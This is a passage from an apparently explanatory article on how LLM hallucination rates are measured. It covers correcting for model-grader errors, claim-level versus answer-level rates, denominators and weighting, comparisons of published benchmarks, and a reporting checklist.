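The designer has to estimate *m* and *a* from claims that people have labelled, so the corrected rate follows the labellers' standard of truth. Suppose a strict grader rejects eight of the student's ten statements, while labellers using the loosest policy reject only the one about Einstein. By their labels, the grader catches the one false claim but also rejects seven of the nine correct ones. The false-alarm share is 78%, and the correction lowers the hallucination rate from 80% to 10%. If the labellers use the strict policy instead, the grader has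 made no mistakes and the rate stays at 80%. A false-alarm share measured under one policy therefore can't correct a rate meant to follow another.

The correction also needs a lot of human labels. If people have labelled $n_w$ wrong and $n_r$ correct claims, and the grader has judged *n* claims in all, the approximate standard error of the corrected rate is

$$\frac{1}{1-m-a}\sqrt{\frac{o(1-o)}{n} + \frac{t^2\,m(1-m)}{n_w} + \frac{(1-t)^2\,a(1-a)}{n_r}}$$

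With 10,000 graded claims and human labels for 100 wrong and 100 correct ones, the corrected rate of 2% has a 95% confidence interval of 5.6 percentage points either way, so the true rate could be anything from zero to 7.6%. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from estimating the false-alarm share. With labels for 2,000 correct claims instead of 100, the interval shrinks to 1.4 points either way. When errors are rare, it is therefore better to have people label more correct claims than more wrong ones. Lee and colleagues add adjustments for small samples and a method for dividing the labels between wrong and correct claims. The formula treats claims as independent, but claims from the same answer often aren't, so it may understate the uncertainty.

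A designer who samples claims by the grader's verdict can skip the correction and add up the errors directly. The cardiology audit by Masimov and colleagues allows this. The grader rejected 606 of 14,880 claims, an observed rate of 4.1%. About 47% of the rejected claims were true errors, as were an estimated 3.2% of the accepted ones, which gives

$$0.041 \times 0.47 + 0.959 \times 0.032 \approx 5.0\%$$

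Given the interval around the 3.2%, this could be anywhere from about 2.6% to 8.3%. The observed rate was fairly close because the missed errors roughly offset the false alarms. These two shares depend on how many claims are wrong, so they don't apply to a better or worse model.

### Graders that miss most errors

A low observed failure rate doesn't show that the true rate is low if the grader catches few errors. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined model graders that check AI agents handling transactions. In one case the observed failure rate was zero, so scaling it up to correct for missed failures still gives zero. For a grader that reported failures in 10% of cases, the paper estimates a true rate between 29% and 56%.

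The paper presents that range only as an illustration because the calculation mixes units. The paper measured how many failure patterns the grader caught, but the correction needs the share caught per conversation turn. Factuality scores can have the same problem, since a miss rate measured on single claims can't correct a rate that counts whole answers.

### Comparing two models

If a grader makes each kind of mistake at the same rate for two models, the difference between their observed hallucination rates is 1 − *m* − *a* times the true difference, so the gap shrinks but doesn't reverse. But a grader's error rates may differ between models, for instance because one model rounds more numbers.

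Suppose model A has a true hallucination rate of 2% and model B has one of 3%. The grader misses 20% of each model's errors. It also rejects 5% of A's correct claims (the false-alarm share), because A often rounds, but only 2% of B's. The observed rates are 6.5% for A and 4.3% for B, so the more accurate model looks worse. Correcting B's rate with A's false-alarm share gives −0.9%. As *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) points out, the estimate is negative whenever the observed rate is lower than the assumed false-alarm share. A negative rate may be due to chance or to using a share from the wrong model.

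In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found such a reversal in real data when comparing Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on questions from MMLU-Pro, a test covering many academic subjects. The table shows Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the grader.

| Method | Biology | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +0.3 |
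| Raw grades | −12.7 | −4.6 |
| One correction for both models | −33.0 | −8.9 |
| Separate human labels for each model | +14.9 | −0.9 |

In biology, the raw grades ranked the better model lower, and the shared correction made the error far larger. Its 95% interval, from −49 to −19, was far from the true value. For biology answers, 1 − *m* − *a* was 0.38 for Qwen and only 0.09 for Gemma, whose answers the grader judged barely better than chance. Dividing by such small numbers magnifies any mismatch between the models.

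PPI++, the method in the last row, starts from the model's accuracy on a human-labelled sample of its own answers. It then adjusts this figure by a fraction of the difference between the grader's scores on the test answers and on the sample. When the grader is poor, the fraction is small and the result depends mostly on the human labels. In biology, PPI++ got the direction of the gap right but overestimated its size.

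Fiedler recommends publishing 1 − *m* − *a* for each model, and the difference between the models, with confidence intervals. These figures can indicate a problem but can't rule one out. In mathematics they looked acceptable, yet applying the shared correction still produced a clear difference between two models that were practically tied.

### From wrong claims to wrong answers

If a share *t* of claims is wrong and errors are independent, the share of answers with at least one error among *k* claims is

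$$1 - (1 - t)^k$$

If 2% of claims are wrong, 33% of 20-claim answers and 55% of 40-claim answers contain at least one error. A model that writes longer answers therefore gets a higher answer-level hallucination rate even if its claims are just as reliable.

Errors often aren't independent, as o3's results suggest. If answers contain 20 claims each and 2% of all claims are wrong, the errors could all fall in 2% of the answers or be spread over 40% of them. In OpenAI's GPT-5 chart, gpt-5-thinking's share of incorrect claims was 65% lower than o3's, and its share of responses with a major incorrect claim was 78% lower, so a developer could honestly advertise either figure.

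False alarms also accumulate across an answer. If a grader wrongly rejects 5% of correct claims, independently of one another, an answer with 20 correct claims has a 64% chance of at least one rejection. If 2% of claims are wrong and the grader misses 20% of those, the measured share of 20-claim answers with at least one error would be 74%, while the true share is 33%. An evaluator who reports answer-level rates should also have people judge whole answers, and measure the grader's mistakes on those.

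### Leaving claims out

The hallucination rate also depends on which claims remain in the denominator. An answer with one false claim and four true ones has a rate of 20%. Adding five true but irrelevant claims lowers it to 10%.

*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* measured the effects of several of these choices with VeriScore. Filtering out irrelevant claims lowered the share of supported claims by 4 to 7 percentage points in biographies and by 11 to 15 in answers to other factual requests. The true effect is probably smaller, because human annotators confirmed only 55% of the filter's removals. Checking the biographies against each person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results lowered the share by about 20 points and changed the ranking of the models.

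One model in that study often gave answers too short to contain any checkable claims. When the researchers scored those answers as zero, 10% of the model's claims on the general requests counted as supported, but when they left those answers out, 78% did. The same model had the highest share of supported claims in biographies, though it averaged 0.4 supported claims per answer. Reports should therefore give the average number of claims and the share of answers with no claims alongside the hallucination rate.

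Leaving out uncheckable claims, such as "Einstein was a wonderful man", is easier to justify, since no evidence could settle them. But the evaluator should publish how many there were. Otherwise a splitter that discards difficult claims will lower the rate without anyone noticing.

### Weighting claims by importance

An evaluator can also give each claim a weight $w_i$ for its importance to the question. If $e_i$ is 1 for a wrong claim and 0 for any other, the weighted rate is

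$$\frac{\sum_i w_i e_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Suppose the student mainly wanted to know what Einstein won the prize for, so the claim about that has a weight of 5 and the other nine have a weight of 1. The rate rises from 10% to 36% under the loosest policy and from 80% to 86% under the strictest. Weighting makes the error that matters most to the student count for more, and here it also narrows the gap between the policies from 70 to 50 percentage points.

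In *All claims are equal, but some claims are more equal than others*, Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025) made small changes to models' answers to 6,733 queries so that key information was missing or false. Existing metrics were largely insensitive to these changes, while the researchers' own metrics, which take relevance and importance into account, detected them more reliably.

Weights give the designer another way to adjust a result after seeing it, so the designer should fix them for each question in advance and also publish the unweighted rate. Weighting also can't penalize an omission unless the answer key lists what a good answer must contain, because the sum otherwise includes only the claims the answer makes.

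### What published rates count

Recent published scores differ in almost every one of these choices.

| Score | What it counts | Grader and human check | Rough or partial claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card | Responses with any error | Neither given | No rule given |
| HalluHard | Claims, but whole responses for coding | GPT-5-mini; two people checked it on 10 responses | A partly supported claim fails |
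| AA-Omniscience | Wrong answers among those not fully correct | A language model | Partial answers have their own label |
| FACTS Grounding | Responses that address the request and are fully supported | Three language models, which the developers compared with human raters | Any unsupported claim fails the response |

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses conversations that users flagged for mistakes, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.4, and also measures how often the new model repeats the flagged error. OpenAI warns that it expects much higher rates than in ordinary use, because these conversations are especially likely to produce hallucinations.

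OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists a rate of 4.2% on an "internal hallucination benchmark", compared with 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, reported that the page changed to 2% and 9.4% within hours and was back to the original figures by the next day. Astra's reduction in the hallucination rate relative to its predecessor therefore went from 66% to 79% and back to 66%. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the model version, the set-up and the run. A few points is a large variation for a rate of 4.2%. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, complained that the system card didn't give the number of test items.

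For Anthropic, *Honesty & Hallucinations* summarizes results from the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. On a multilingual test of facts, the model answered 12.1% of the questions incorrectly and said it was unsure about 55.2%. If it got the rest right, its error rate could be any of these:

- 12% of all questions
- 27% of the questions it attempted
- 18% of the questions it didn't get right

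AA-Omniscience, which the company Artificial Analysis introduced in 2025, divides the number of wrong answers by the number of questions the model didn't get right, including those it declined. This measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining when it doesn't know. A model that gets 90 of 100 questions right, gets 9 wrong and declines one has a hallucination rate of 90%. A model that gets 50 right, gets 10 wrong and declines 40 has a rate of 20%, although it gave more wrong answers.

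In Google's FACTS Grounding benchmark, models answer from a supplied document. Subtracting a model's score from 100 doesn't give its hallucination rate, because a response can also fail by not addressing the request.

In *HALLUHARD*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) built 950 questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and coding, and continued each conversation for three turns. Outside coding, models had to cite a source for every factual claim. A claim fails if the citation is wrong or the source doesn't fully support it, so a true claim with the wrong year in its citation counts as a hallucination. The grader's instructions for legal claims make this strict policy explicit: "Do not 'round up' partial matches."

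Two people labelled more than 120 claims from 10 responses about research papers. They agreed with each other about whether the source supported the claim in 92.5% of cases, and the grader agreed with their joint verdicts in 87.9%. The sample is small for correcting rates in four subjects, and it didn't cover three of them.

HalluHard's headline figure averages three claim-level rates with a response-level rate for coding. By that average, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search had a hallucination rate of 30.2% and GPT-5.2-thinking with web search had 38.2%. On the three claim-level subjects alone, the rates are 30.6% and 45.7%, which nearly doubles the gap. GPT-5.2-thinking had a much lower rate in coding, 15.8% to Claude's 29.0%.

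### A reporting checklist

Anyone who publishes a hallucination rate should give readers enough detail to recalculate it and to judge whether a difference between models is real.

1. Define a failure, the unit and the denominator. Explain how declined questions, uncheckable claims and answers without claims enter the score, and give the average number of claims per answer.
2. Publish the rules for rounded numbers, missing scope and idealizations, with the grader's full instructions.
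3. Say how many prompts there were, where they came from and whether anyone chose them for difficulty.
4. Name the splitter, the evidence source and its date, and the grader's model, version and provider.
5. Report the human check for each model tested: who labelled the claims and under which policy, how many correct and wrong claims they labelled, how often they agreed, and how often the grader missed errors or raised false alarms.
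6. Give the observed rate and any corrected rate, with confidence intervals and the method of correction. Calculate the intervals by resampling whole answers, because claims within an answer aren't independent.
7. Run the splitter and grader more than once and report the spread. In the reproduction study that used VeriScore, two runs on the same responses extracted identical lists of claims less than half the time.
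8. Keep a dated record of every change to a published figure, with the reason.
9. Grade the same answers under a strict and a lenient policy, and publish both results.

### The same answers under two policies

The figures below are invented. Every model wrote 50 answers with 20 claims apiece, and the grader recorded why each claim might fail. The strict policy fails all four kinds of claim in the upper rows, while the lenient policy fails only claims that are false on every reasonable reading.

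| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Rounded numbers within the tolerance | 40 | 10 |
| True once the usual scope is supplied | 25 | 10 |
| Idealizations that suit the question | 15 | 10 |
| False on every reasonable reading | 20 | 40 |
| **Wrong claims, strict policy** | 100 of 1,000 (10%) | 70 of 1,000 (7%) |
| **Wrong claims, lenient policy** | 20 of 1,000 (2%) | 40 of 1,000 (4%) |
| **Answers with an error, strict policy** | 38 of 50 (76%) | 24 of 50 (48%) |
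| **Answers with an error, lenient policy** | 14 of 50 (28%) | 12 of 50 (24%) |

Model A rounds and simplifies more than Model B but makes half as many plain errors. Its claim-level hallucination rate is higher than Model B's under the strict policy and lower under the lenient policy. Model B has the lower answer-level hallucination rate under both policies because its plain errors are concentrated in a few answers. A developer could truthfully present either model as more factual by publishing only one of these four comparisons.
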